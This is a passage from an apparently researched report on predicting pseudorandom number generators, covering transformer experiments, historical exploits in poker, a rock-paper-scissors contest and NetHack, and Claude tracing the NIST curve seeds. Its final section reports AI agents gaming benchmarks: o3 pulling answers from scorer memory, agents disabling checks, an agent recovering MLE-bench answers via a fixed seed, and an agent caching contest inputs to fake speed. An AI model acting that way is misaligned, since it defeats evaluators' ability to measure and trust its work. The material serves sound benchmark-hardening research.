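For the toy generator and r = 4, the new multiplier is 625, which is 1 modulo 16, and the new constant is 468, which is 4 modulo 16, so jumping four places just adds 4 modulo 16. In any full-period LCG whose modulus is a power of two, a jump of 2^k places leaves the lowest k binary digits unchanged and shortens the periods of the others.

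Tao and colleagues found several signs that their one-layer network uses this method for the modulus 2,048, whose numbers have 11 binary digits. As the network saw more of a sequence, its accuracy jumped at positions that are powers of two, where another digit became predictable. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its digits, yet its internal representation separated even numbers from odd ones and grouped numbers by their remainder when divided by 4. Its attention head relied most on the number that was a power of two places back, using the largest power that the sequence so far allowed.

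The researchers then blocked every connection to earlier positions except the strongest. The network could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones. Restoring the second-strongest connection improved the copying but helped little with the high digits, so the network must calculate the high digits by combining weaker signals from other positions. This experiment is better evidence than attention patterns alone because it tests what happens when part of the mechanism is missing.

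When the modulus is unknown, the network also has to estimate it. One attention head picks out the largest numbers so far, which give a rough estimate because every number in the sequence is smaller than the modulus. In one case the estimate was about 2,033 for a true value of 2,048. When the researchers replaced this head's output with its output for a sequence with modulus 1,024, the network often predicted numbers below 1,024. Other heads group numbers by their remainders on division by small primes, and removing one of these heads made predictions of the corresponding digits worse. Tao and colleagues could not fully explain how the network then calculates the high digits.

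### Generators that scramble their output

The low digits of an LCG repeat with short periods. Permuted congruential generators (PCGs) are designed to hide this well-known weakness by scrambling and shortening each state of an internal LCG before outputting it.

One version turns a 16-bit state into an 8-bit output. If the state is 10110010 11010110, the generator compares the two halves digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ, which gives 01100100. The first three digits of the state, 101, are 5 in binary, so the generator moves the last five digits of the result to the front and outputs 00100011, or 35. Because the high digits of the state influence every digit of the output, no output digit has a short period.

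Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers with up to about 50 million weights on several kinds of PCG, again testing them on unseen multipliers and constants. For the version just described, the number of outputs needed for 90% accuracy was about half the square root of the modulus:

| State and output size | Outputs needed for 90% accuracy | Accuracy with more outputs |
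|---|---|---|
| 18 and 9 bits | about 256 | 99.1% at the 512th |
| 20 and 10 bits | about 512 | 97.0% at the 640th |
| 22 and 11 bits | about 1,024 | 92.6% at the 1,279th |

The same rule gave 128 outputs for the 16-bit state. Scrambling makes prediction harder, since the number of outputs needed to predict a plain LCG grows only as the fourth root of the modulus. Accuracy still jumped at powers of two, so some of the regular pattern in the digits remains after scrambling.

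A single network also learned four types of generator at once: three kinds of PCG and an LCG that releases only its high digits. It exceeded 90% accuracy on all of them after 512 outputs, whereas networks trained on one type were nearly perfect after about 128. The combined network also had to identify the type of generator, and by the 128th output its internal activity clearly differed between types, although the training sequences had no type labels.

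Hiding most of each number did little to prevent prediction. When a linear congruential generator with a 16-bit state output only the highest bit of each number, a transformer trained on such sequences predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

For generators with larger states, networks learned better with a curriculum, in which training moves from easier to harder examples. A network trained directly on the 20-bit generator was 4% accurate at the 640th output after 75,000 training steps. The researchers reached 97% by starting from a network that had already learned the 18-bit generator and initially drawing 1% of the training sequences from that generator.

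Unlike published attacks on PCGs, Tao and Barkeshli's networks do not need to be given the multiplier, but the generators in the experiments were small enough for direct search. The researchers estimate that trying every possible multiplier, constant and state takes about 3.75 × m^2.5 operations, where m is the modulus, and needs about five outputs. For a 16-bit state, that is some four trillion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. The network needed 128 outputs and about four hours of training on two data-centre processors. Once trained, however, it used much less computation per sequence than a search, and this advantage grew with the modulus.

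NumPy's default generator is a PCG with a 128-bit state. If the square-root rule held at that size, a network would need 2^63 outputs, or about nine quintillion. Extrapolating from 22 bits to 128 is too uncertain for a forecast, but the estimate gives little reason to expect the same training method to work on the full-sized generator. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack that, with the multiplier known, recovered that generator's state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time.

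### Earlier attacks and the Mersenne Twister

Networks reached perfect accuracy on some full-sized generators several years earlier, with considerable human help. *Cracking Random Number Generators using Machine Learning* (Hassan, 2021) studied xorshift128, a fast generator whose state consists of its last four 32-bit outputs. A small network learned to predict the next output from those four, and it made no errors on 100,000 numbers from a new seed.

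An earlier network for the same generator, with 36 times as many weights, had predicted over 95% of individual bits correctly, but Hassan found that it got the whole number right only about 26% of the time. Success rates per bit can therefore make a predictor look much better than it is. Hassan also concluded that the method requires an understanding of the generator's design, which determined the network's form and inputs.

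Fox-IT's *Cracking Random Number Generators using Machine Learning*, the second part of the same series, deals with the Mersenne Twister. Each new internal value of this generator depends on the values 227, 623 and 624 places earlier. The researchers trained one small network to predict the new value from only those three, and another to undo the scrambling the generator applies before output. They trained both on internal values from their own copy of the generator. Each network made no errors on a million new examples from a different seed.

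People had therefore solved the hardest part, finding the three relevant values among hundreds, before training began. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (Abdolrahimi Zarnagh and Motazedifard, 2026) presents a program that contains both this kind of network and a conventional attack. The paper concludes that the network merely fits a function that was already known. The network needs the same 624 outputs as the conventional attack and is no faster.

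Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, did not select the inputs in this way. They first proved that a transformer with 17 layers can in principle carry out the Mersenne Twister's calculation step by step. Because training may not find the weights needed to do this, they also trained a 12-layer transformer on outputs cut to 8, 12 or 16 bits. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training data, which is possible by memorising alone. In the 8-bit experiment, each sequence had only 256 numbers, too few to include the value 624 places back, so the network most likely memorised them.

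In a separate test, the network predicted 8-bit and 12-bit sequences with accuracies of 70% to 80%. Li and Zeng don't say whether the test sequences came from new seeds or how many earlier numbers the network saw, so the result is weak evidence that a transformer can infer the Mersenne Twister's state without help.

### Recognising a generator and running a known method

Someone who recognises a weak generator usually doesn't need to train a network to predict it. *Recovering the state of xorshift128* (2026) shows that four outputs of that generator reveal its complete state, so anyone who has seen them can run it from there. For the Mersenne Twister, 624 complete outputs are enough to calculate the 19,937-bit state exactly. By comparison, the largest PCG state that Tao and Barkeshli's transformers handled had 22 bits.

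The limits of trained networks are therefore a poor guide to what an AI agent could predict. An agent that can write and run code could identify the generator, perhaps from the benchmark's own source files, and apply a published method for predicting it. The agent that guessed the seed in the bandit test did something similar with an ordinary search program.

General language models can also do some of the arithmetic without running code. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, gave models the code of a simple generator and a seed, and asked for the resulting number. When asked for a digit from 0 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 94.3% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, scored 97.5%, but the smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 1.7 billion weights, scored only 21.3%. The models often failed on a task that required two successive random numbers, because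 the generator's state was very large by the second step and they made mistakes multiplying it.

These models had the rule and the seed, so they only had to calculate forwards. An observer who has only the outputs must work backwards, which is usually harder. No published study appears to have tested whether a general language model can infer an unfamiliar generator from outputs in its prompt. Tao and colleagues' networks inferred rules from a prompt, but they had been trained only on LCG sequences.

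Gu and colleagues also found that language models are poor sources of random numbers. They told three Gemini models to act as a security patrol and inspect each of four servers equally often. An attacker who knew how often a model inspected each server, and always chose the least inspected one, would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the model had chosen evenly. An evaluator who asks a language model to pick test items at random could therefore get a predictable selection even when no weak PRNG is involved.

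Letting the models run code did not solve this by itself. They usually called Python's random number function without setting a seed, and the results repeated across runs, probably because the software environment started the generator from the same state each time. The choices became more reliable when the researchers told the models to set a different seed for each run, for example from the current time. That instruction improves variety, but the current time can be easy to guess, so it is not a suitable secret for a test.

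### From raw output to test items

The trained transformers received long, unbroken sequences of numbers in the order the generator produced them. A model taking a benchmark usually sees what a program made with the numbers, such as the layout of a level or the order of a list. The program may have used several random numbers to place one object and discarded others. In a game, the player's actions may also affect how many numbers the program draws.

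An evaluator shouldn't count on this processing to keep the generator's state secret. The experiment with single-bit outputs suggests that seeing part of each output can be enough for prediction if there are many observations. But the experiments did not include irregular gaps, or sequences in which the network had to work out which number controlled which feature. The base used to write the numbers also affected the result. With new moduli, Tao and colleagues found that base 256 helped with powers of two and base 243 with powers of three, because these bases make the repeating digits easier to see.

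A real environment may be easier than the transformers' test in one respect. Its generator normally has fixed constants, so a model could learn them over many training episodes instead of inferring them each time. Once the model knows the constants of a plain LCG with fully visible output, each number determines the next. But the transformers got a correction for every wrong prediction, while a game-playing agent gets only a reward, which it may earn without predicting anything.

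How well a model can predict the generator also depends on how the evaluator seeds it. If the generator runs on from one item to the next, the model can collect clues across the whole test. Giving each item its own independent seed prevents this. Even a PCG with a 16-bit state would then be hard for one of the trained transformers to predict if an item revealed only 20 or 30 outputs, although a direct search could still succeed.

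### Tests on cryptographic output

By definition, no efficient predictor, including a neural network, can predict the output of a cryptographically strong generator noticeably better than by guessing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds that this is equivalent to the generator passing every efficient test of randomness. Experiments so far are consistent with such generators being unpredictable, but can't prove it.

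In *Machine Learning Cryptanalysis of a Quantum Random Number Generator* (2019), a network trained on 250 million 8-bit numbers did no better than guessing. The numbers came from quantum measurements, which the researchers processed with AES, a standard cipher. The researchers also tried the network on a congruential generator to check that it could find a pattern where one existed. The main test doesn't show whether the quantum source or the cipher prevented prediction.

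Abdolrahimi Zarnagh and Motazedifard likewise found no pattern in quantum random numbers and took this as evidence that such numbers are superior. Their program searched only for the Mersenne Twister and a simpler family of generators. It should also find nothing in the output of a good cryptographic generator, so the test can't distinguish that output from quantum random numbers.

A failed prediction is weak evidence of security, because networks also fail on generators that are easy to break by other means. In *Strengthening the No-Go Theorem for QRNGs* (2025), a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, predicted the next 8-bit number of one LCG with 95.6% accuracy. For another modulus, changing the LCG's constants reduced the network's accuracy from 60.0% to 1.6%, against 0.4% for guessing, although the change did not make the generator cryptographically strong.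 Tao and Barkeshli's 20-bit PCG also looked almost unpredictable until they changed the training procedure.

*Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning* (2026) describes a broader test, in which networks had to distinguish encryptions of an all-zero message from encryptions of random messages. This should be impossible if the encryption method is secure. The networks' accuracy stayed close to 50% for ML-KEM and HQC, two methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

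However, the networks could tell the two kinds of message apart when the researchers used AES and deliberately reused a counter or starting value that should change every time. The all-zero messages then encrypted to a small set of recurring values, while the random messages still encrypted to a wide range. The networks recognised this repetition without breaking the cipher.

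## Where have weak generators been exploited in practice?

People have exploited weak generators to see other players' cards in online poker, to win at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that played randomly, and to finish the game NetHack in minutes. In October 2026, an AI model used similar reasoning to work out the origin of some unexplained numbers in a cryptographic standard. Each case involved knowing or guessing the algorithm, then searching a small set of seeds or working backwards from the output.

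### Online poker

In 1999, Arkin, Hill and colleagues at Reliable Software Technologies examined the software behind PlanetPoker, an online card room where people played for money. ASF Software, which supplied most online poker games, had published its shuffling algorithm to convince players that the game was fair, but *How we Learned to Cheat in Online Poker* explains that the algorithm made the team suspicious.

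A deck of 52 cards has 52! possible orders, or about 2^226. Before each deal, the program returned the deck to its original order and restarted its generator from a new seed, so each seed always produced the same shuffle. The generator accepted only 32-bit seeds, and the program used the clock's count of milliseconds since midnight as the seed, which reduced the possibilities further. Once the researchers had roughly matched their clock to the server's, only about 200,000 shuffles remained. They could test about 2 million seeds a minute on an ordinary computer of the time.

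| What limits the shuffle | Possible orders | Bits | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fair shuffle) | 52! | 226 | Never in practice |
| A 32-bit seed | 4.3 billion | 32 | 36 hours |
| Milliseconds since midnight | 86.4 million | 26 | 43 minutes |
| A roughly matched clock | about 200,000 | 18 | 6 seconds |

In Texas Hold'em, the version of poker on offer, each player gets two private cards, and after a round of betting the dealer turns up three shared ones. A player can identify the shuffle from these five cards, because they can appear in about 312 million sequences and the 200,000 candidates would include an accidental match only about once in 1,500 hands. The team's program then displayed everyone's cards and all the cards still to come, with three rounds of betting left. After finding one correct seed, the researchers could match the clocks to within a few seconds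 and identify later shuffles in under a second.

The shuffle also favored some orders over others, because the program swapped each card with one from almost anywhere in the deck. If a program shuffles three cards by swapping each in turn with any of the three, there are 27 equally likely sequences of swaps. These produce only six possible orders, and 27 is not divisible by 6, so the orders cannot be equally likely. Three of them come up five times in 27, and the other three come up four times. A patient gambler could gain a small edge from such a bias. Correcting it would have made the shuffle statistically fair, but a cheat would still have had only 200,000 possible shuffles to search.

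McGraw (1999), a member of the team, announced the flaw on a security mailing list in *Internet Gambling Exploit*. ASF changed its algorithm after the researchers contacted it, but the researchers did not examine the new version. They recommended a corrected shuffle and a set of seeds too large to search during a game. They did not object to publishing the algorithm, since a good shuffle shouldn't depend on secrecy.

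They also thought an ordinary generator with evenly distributed output would be good enough if players couldn't find the seed. That advice is too lenient for a test today, because an observer can sometimes calculate such a generator's state from its output.

### The rock-paper-scissors contest

In the same month, Darse Billings was organising a contest for programs that play rock-paper-scissors, also known as RoShamBo. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average against any opponent but can't take advantage of weak ones. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, a series of posts to an online discussion group, Billings (1999) told entrants not to submit a random player because it was guaranteed to finish in the middle of the table.

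Tim Dierks submitted a program called Nostradamus that reverse-engineered random(), the C library function behind the organiser's random player. It scored 100% against that player. In theory, random play breaks even when the opponent can't predict the next move.

Billings declared Nostradamus the winner of an unofficial "supermodified" class and kept it out of the official event. The contest rules already described attempts to crack random() as "not in the spirit of the competition", and Billings added that another generator might replace random(). Banning the method was enough in a friendly contest where entrants sent in their source code. An evaluator who relies on such a ban must be able to detect violations.

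Entrants could supply their own generator, but it had to start from a fixed seed so that Billings could reproduce the results.

### NetHack's public server

Of these cases, the public NetHack server nethack.alt.org most resembles an AI evaluation. Players send their moves to the server, which runs the game and records the results. They can read the game's source code but can't alter the server's copy, so other players value a win there more than one on a home computer. Random numbers determine the layout of the dungeon, the damage from a monster's attack and whether drinking from a fountain grants a wish.

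The server originally used the current time, in whole seconds, as the seed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a player who knew only the date of a game faced less than 17 bits of uncertainty, and one who had noted when the game started faced almost none. Sartak (2009) explains in *Predicting and controlling NetHack's randomness* that two games started in the same second with the same character would stay identical as long as the player made the same moves in both.

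This let a player search for a lucky game at home and then start it on the server at the right second. Sartak searched thousands of openings for one whose first level contained a wand of wishing, one of the most valuable objects in the game. Sartak then found such a wand on the server three times in one day, and each time got the character killed by kicking the wand, to demonstrate the flaw without claiming a win.

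Players could also find the seed of a game that had already begun. Sartak learned of this when another player watching the game correctly said that a pile of gold across the room contained 70 pieces. The other player had found the seed and looked at the pile in an identical copy of the game.

According to NetHackWiki's *Random number generator*, an administrator changed the server to take its seed from the operating system's random source instead of the time, so players could no longer predict it from the clock. But in February 2009, a player called Adeon showed that players could still work out the seed from random events during the game. Some actions had random effects without using up a turn, so a player could collect clues without the game advancing. Once the player knew the seed, they could use the same actions to skip unfavourable random numbers until the next drink from a fountain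 would grant a wish.

Sartak proposed replacing the seed after every hundred or so random numbers, before a player had seen enough to work it out. The new seeds had to be truly random, or a player could predict them too. The server was using this fix by 3 March.

Sartak rejected taking every number from a physical source of randomness because a server with fifty players would soon exhaust the supply. A cryptographically strong generator would have avoided this problem because it needs only one long secret seed.

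#### Seven minutes and fifteen seconds

Some years later, a character named SWAGGINZZZ finished NetHack on the same server in 7 minutes 15 seconds and 2,087 turns. Aransentin, Breggan and colleagues describe the bot behind this run in *SWAGGINZZZ*. A person spent the first six minutes looking for a suitable fountain, and the bot played the rest in about a minute. The team wanted to set records for speed, fewest turns and highest score in one game. It set the first two but gave up the third because the extra moves would have put too much load on the server.

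The run was possible because the game's generator accepted only 2^32 different seeds. The team calculated the opening for each seed in advance, partly on rented 72-core computers, because trying the seeds one by one during a game would have taken weeks. They stored the openings in a sorted table of about 100 gigabytes, where looking up a seed took at most 32 steps. With the seed, the bot could try out its moves in a copy of the game and send the server only those that had worked.

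Choosing a seed at random therefore does not protect a generator that has too few possible seeds. Even if the operating system picks one of the 2^32 seeds perfectly at random, a table of all 2^32 will contain it, and the team has to build the table only once. A similar table for 64-bit seeds would take up about 430 billion gigabytes. An evaluator who draws seeds from a secure source should also check how many different seeds the generator accepts, because some programs shorten a long seed before using it.

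The periodic reseeding introduced in 2009 would also have stopped the bot, since its predictions would have failed as soon as the seed changed. The reseeding therefore can't have been active during this run. Aransentin and colleagues mention a new seed only when a player reloads a saved game. NetHackWiki dates the run to version 3.6.1 but doesn't explain what happened to the earlier protection or record a later fix.

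The bot had trouble whenever the game depended on something other than the seed. In one part of the dungeon, NetHack names corpses after former players if it has a record of any. The server had such records and the bot's copy did not, so the two used different quantities of random numbers and fell out of sync. The inhabitants of ant nests also depended on when the game began. Differences like these ruined several attempts, which the team played under other character names and then abandoned. They delayed the team but did not protect the server, because anyone with the source code could eventually find them.

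### The unexplained numbers in the NIST curves

In October 2026, an internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude identified the generator that had produced a set of numbers NIST published in 2000. Cryptographers had been unable to explain the numbers.

The numbers belong to ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures, which let people check that a message came from the holder of a particular private key. The calculations use an elliptic curve. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives the equation of the NIST curves as

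y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p),

where p is a large prime number. The designers derived b by putting a 160-bit number through SHA-1, a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can easily steer the result. The standard calls this 160-bit number a seed, but it is an input to the hash function and not the seed of a generator. It is clearer to call it a curve seed.

The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had supplied the curve seeds without saying where they came from. The hash function prevented the agency from choosing b directly, but the agency could still have tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness only it knew about. The published numbers therefore could not prove that the curves were random, despite the label "verifiably random". Cook considers the suspicion reasonable because the NSA did put a backdoor into another standard, the random number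 generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

The usual, more innocent explanation was that Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who produced the curve seeds, had made them by hashing a humorous English sentence. He remembered it as something like "Jerry deserves a raise" but could not recall the exact words. In 2023, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the original sentence, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity. He addressed *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* to password crackers, who are good at guessing sentences.

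#### How Claude identified the generator

No such sentence existed. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026), an Anthropic employee gave Claude the problem without mentioning the story about the sentence. Claude solved it in less than half an hour. It guessed that a programmer in the 1990s would have used a random number function from the standard C library, and wrote a program to look for traces of one (Owen, 2026, *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*).

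Some of the curve seeds had a zero at the start of every 32-bit group. Anthropic put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 5,810. The C library function lrand48 would produce this pattern. It uses a linear congruential generator with a 48-bit internal state and returns only the top 31 bits, so the first bit of each 32-bit group is zero.

The seeds for the five best-known curves contained less of each generator state, so Claude used an established mathematical method to reconstruct the missing parts. It could then run the generator backwards, which is as easy as running it forwards. For example, the toy generator x → (5x + 3) mod 16 takes 7 to 6, and the rule x → 13(x − 3) mod 16 takes 6 back to 7. This rule undoes every step because 5 times 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16.

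The program that generated these five curve seeds, and five more from an older standard, started its random number generator from the clock, in seconds since the beginning of 1970. It then took 20 bytes at a time from the generator and tested whether they gave a usable curve. All ten starting times fell between May 1997 and April 1998. For P-256, the curve behind many of the web's secure connections, the program started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and reached the published curve seed on the 1,842nd attempt.

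Valsorda checked the answer with a separate program, which regenerated the published numbers. Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) refers to the function drand48, which uses the same generator as lrand48 but returns fractions. The match can't be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even with 10,000 attempts from each starting time, a search would cover only about 2^39 of the 2^160 possible curve seeds. The chance of finding a given seed by accident would be about 1 in 10^36.

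The Anthropic team included Steve Weis, whose research into the story of the forgotten sentence had inspired the bounty. The team gave the prize to the Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit that runs a free certificate service for websites. Robinson (2026) writes for the group in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that the answer strengthens confidence in the cryptography behind much of the web.

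#### Why this is no flaw in the curves

The curve seeds were public from the start, and nobody's security depended on their being unpredictable. An ECDSA user is safe as long as an attacker can't calculate the private key from the public one, and the private key doesn't come from the 1997 program. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic therefore tells readers they don't need to do anything.

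A small number of possible starting times ruined the poker game, but here a similar limit is reassuring because it shows how little choice the NSA had. In 2017, the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how someone with 70 bits of freedom in choosing a curve seed might have aimed for a hypothetical class of weak curves. Valsorda calculates that being free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, would have given the agency barely 30 bits, or about a trillionth of the choices the technique requires.

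The main open question is why the program skipped some candidates that would have worked. For P-256, the 876th attempt already gave a suitable curve, but the program continued to the 1,842nd. That was surprisingly late, since Valsorda had estimated in 2023 that a search for this curve had a 99% chance of ending before attempt 1,175. Across all ten curves, the program skipped 11 suitable candidates. The tests themselves may have used up random numbers, or a bug may have given the wrong result about half the time, but neither explanation has been confirmed. Anthropic considers deliberate weakening implausible because so few candidates were skipped.

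Claude also failed to explain the curve seed of B-163, which belongs to a separate and little-used family of curves. It traced four others in that family, but only by assuming that the program had halved the clock reading. It explained the base point of P-192, the fixed point from which users calculate their public keys, but not those of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521. Antipov (2026) points out in the Russian news report *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ* that the discovery makes a hidden backdoor much less likely but doesn't mathematically rule one out.

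#### What a general model has changed

Recognising a weak generator from so little output used to take a specialist who knew which old functions to suspect and which mathematics would reveal their state. Claude, a general model, has now identified the function and applied the mathematics in one session. Each curve seed is only 20 bytes long, far less data than the trained transformers needed, although Claude's task was easier because the generator's constants were published.

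The bounty went unclaimed for three years, which makes the problem look harder than it was. Most people were looking for an English sentence, which no amount of computing power would have found. Claude's important contribution was a better guess about what a programmer would have done in 1997. Cook stresses that the search still took a lot of brute force and does not show that language models threaten encryption.

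The result suggests that evaluators can't count on an old or little-known generator going unrecognised. However, a person told Claude that the numbers were worth investigating, whereas an agent taking a test would have to notice this itself or happen to investigate them.

### A signature library with a weak fallback

Claude had found another weak generator in March 2026, this time from source code. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M* (2026) describes a flaw in jsrsasign, a JavaScript library that creates keys and digital signatures. The library looked for a cryptographic source of random numbers where web browsers provide one. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, did not provide one there, so the library silently fell back on Math.random(), JavaScript's ordinary random number function, and the time.

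The library used these numbers to fill a 256-byte key for a second generator. Such a key could hold 2,048 bits of entropy, but this one had far less because Math.random() has only 128 bits of internal state. Even 128 bits would be too many to guess, but an observer can calculate the state from a few outputs, and other parts of the same program might reveal some, for example in request IDs. NetHack's server, by contrast, had a well-chosen seed but too few possible seeds.

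An attacker who reconstructed the generator's state could have predicted the secret one-time number used in each ECDSA signature. Anyone who knows that number can calculate the private key from a single signature and then forge others. The flaw affected the Node.js package up to version 11.1.1.

Claude found the problem by analysing the code, and Anthropic had not reproduced the attack by running it. Calif, a security company that reviewed the report, confirmed the flaw and also rated it high severity. Anthropic recommended that the library use the cryptographic source Node.js already provides. It also suggested a standard way to calculate the one-time number without a random number generator. Calif reported the flaw to the library's maintainer on 12 April 2026, and a patch came out the same day.

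## Have language-model agents exploited predictable test inputs?

In several benchmarks and contests, language-model agents have exploited inputs that they had already seen or whose pattern they could work out. Most of the public cases involve programs for graphics processors. Reports of agents using a seed are rare. In the constructed bandit problem, one agent copied a visible seed and another found the seed by trial and error. In a benchmark audit, an agent told to look for flaws recovered hidden answers using a fixed seed. There appears to be no public report of an agent reconstructing a generator's internal state from its outputs to pass a test.

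### The fixed seed in MLE-bench

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten benchmarks using BenchJack, their system that directs a coding agent to look for ways of scoring well on a benchmark without doing the tasks. It produced working exploits for all ten and came close to a perfect score on nine.

One of the ten was MLE-bench, in which agents train machine-learning models on data from past competitions on the website Kaggle. MLE-bench creates its own hidden test set by randomly setting aside part of the public competition data. The scripts that do this always use the seed 0, and the agent can read them. Anyone who downloads the original data and repeats the split knows which rows are in the test set and what their answers are. File permissions protected the stored answers, but the agent could recalculate them. BenchJack got a perfect score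 in 74 of 75 competitions.

A secret seed would not fully fix the problem, because the answers would still be in the public data. The evaluator would also have to block the download or use unpublished data.

Wang and colleagues sort benchmark flaws into eight classes, such as poor separation between agent and evaluator, gaps in the scoring logic and excessive permissions. Neither the classes nor the 30 questions in their checklist for benchmark designers cover predictable randomness. They classify the MLE-bench flaw as "answers shipped with the test". That describes the result fairly, but a designer could follow the checklist's advice to keep answer files away from the agent and still leave the seed in a script the agent can read.

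### Easier ways to cheat

Agents have probably had little reason to predict random numbers, because many tests had easier ways to get a high score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring software had already calculated the correct answer for comparison. o3's program searched the software's memory for that answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. Unpredictable inputs would not have prevented this, because the answer was in memory whatever the inputs were.

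METR, which evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one collection of tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on another collection, where o3 could see the whole scoring function. METR suggests this visibility may explain the difference, though the tasks in the second collection were also harder and the surrounding software was different.

Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, searched transcripts of earlier evaluations for cheating. They found agents that looked up solutions online, installed newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair, disabled checks, and crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.1% to 4.8% of the transcripts, depending on the benchmark and the method. None of the examples in their summary involves a seed. According to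 NIST's fuller account, Scale AI also caught models searching the internet for benchmark answers.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a later example of the same pattern. An automated review by the software company Cursor classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on a coding benchmark as retrieved from a known fix.

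These searches are weak evidence that agents never use seeds to predict test inputs. A line of code that seeds a random number generator with 42 looks ordinary, so a reviewer could miss it more easily than a downloaded answer key.

An agent may also learn which test case it faces from a label. *CausalGame* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents experiment on a simulated system to find out what causes what. Some agents' reports were suspiciously well informed, and the developers found that the interface had leaked the hidden scenario's name. They masked the name and blocked access to the simulator's administrative pages. Such a name can be as useful as a seed if it tells the agent which of a few known scenarios it is in.

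### Random inputs in KernelBench

In KernelBench, language models write kernels, which are programs that run on a graphics processor. The benchmark runs each kernel and a slow but correct reference program on the same random arrays of numbers, and checks that the outputs have the same shape and agree within a tolerance. The speed-up is the reference program's running time divided by the kernel's.

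Random inputs can show that a program calculates the right function only if different inputs produce noticeably different outputs. In some early KernelBench tasks, they did not. One example is the mean of a softmax. A softmax turns a list of n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. For a list of four, a program that ignores its input and returns 0.25 passes with every seed. When METR re-evaluated the benchmark, it filtered out 43 tasks for reasons that included constant outputs and outputs that barely changed between seeds.

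Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how the maintainers changed the faulty tasks so that outputs vary with the inputs, and replaced the tasks they could not fix. They also added an option to draw inputs from several distributions, including ones with only positive numbers or more extreme values, although the default is still a standard normal distribution. A new seed changes the numbers but not their distribution, so this option protects against shortcuts that still work under a new seed. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut was one of these, because it depended on inputs never being negative.

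Most of the cheating the maintainers saw did not rely on predictable inputs. Models called existing library routines instead of writing kernels, or wrote kernels and never used them. Some programs did nothing and passed because the memory they returned still contained the reference program's answer. Others did computation that the timer did not measure.

Because new exploits kept appearing, the maintainers recommend checking every result against the hardware's maximum speed. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 processor can perform at most about 990 trillion such operations per second, so a reported time below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong. This check can catch an exploit even if nobody knows how it works, but it misses any exploit that produces a plausible time.

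#### Published exploits and an automated repair

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 15 ways of cheating on KernelBench from public reports, none of which involves predicting a seed. Eleven interfere with the timing or the correctness check, including one that stores results and returns them when the benchmark reuses an input. Another skips a redundant step in the task.

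The other three rely on the statistics of the inputs. Some tasks calculate a loss, a measure of how far predictions are from their targets. If the predictions and targets are independent standard normal numbers, the average squared difference is close to 2. With a million pairs, it typically differs from 2 by about 0.003, so a program can return 2 without looking at the data. Even a cryptographically strong generator would not prevent this, because the average is nearly the same for every seed.

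Zhong and colleagues also automated repairing benchmarks. One language model looks for an exploit, a second changes the scoring software to block it, and a solver checks that legitimate solutions still pass. On KernelBench, the solver was the reference program. They tested the repaired scoring software with 133 attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro to use the published exploits, and the success rate fell from 62% to 0%.

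The final version had six layers of defence, including cryptographically unpredictable seeds. The paper does not explain which attack prompted this layer, and the overall result doesn't show how much it contributed. At first, the repairs rejected every honest solution in the test because the reference program did not use a standard feature that other programs need. The researchers then had the model that wrote the repairs relax two of the checks. After that, 98% of Gemini's honest attempts passed and the exploits still failed.

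### Contests that timed old inputs

A program can predict a test input exactly if it has already processed that input. In July 2026, an AI agent exploited repeated test inputs to take first place in a contest run by GPU MODE, a community of graphics programmers. The agent described the exploit in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, which it wrote under the name Twinkle.

The task was to calculate many matrices' eigenvalues and eigenvectors, which describe how much and in which directions each matrix stretches space. The contest software generated a list of matrices, ran each program on them once without timing it, and then timed it on the same matrices. Twinkle's program did the calculation during the untimed run and stored the results. In the timed run, it recognised each group of matrices from 256 sampled numbers and returned the stored answer. Every answer passed the correctness check.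 The program averaged 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 7.1 for the second-placed entry and about 30 for Twinkle's best program without stored answers.

The entry has since disappeared from the ranking. Twinkle recommends using a different, undisclosed seed for every timed call. A single secret seed would not be enough, because a program could store the answer the first time it received the matrix and return it on every later call.

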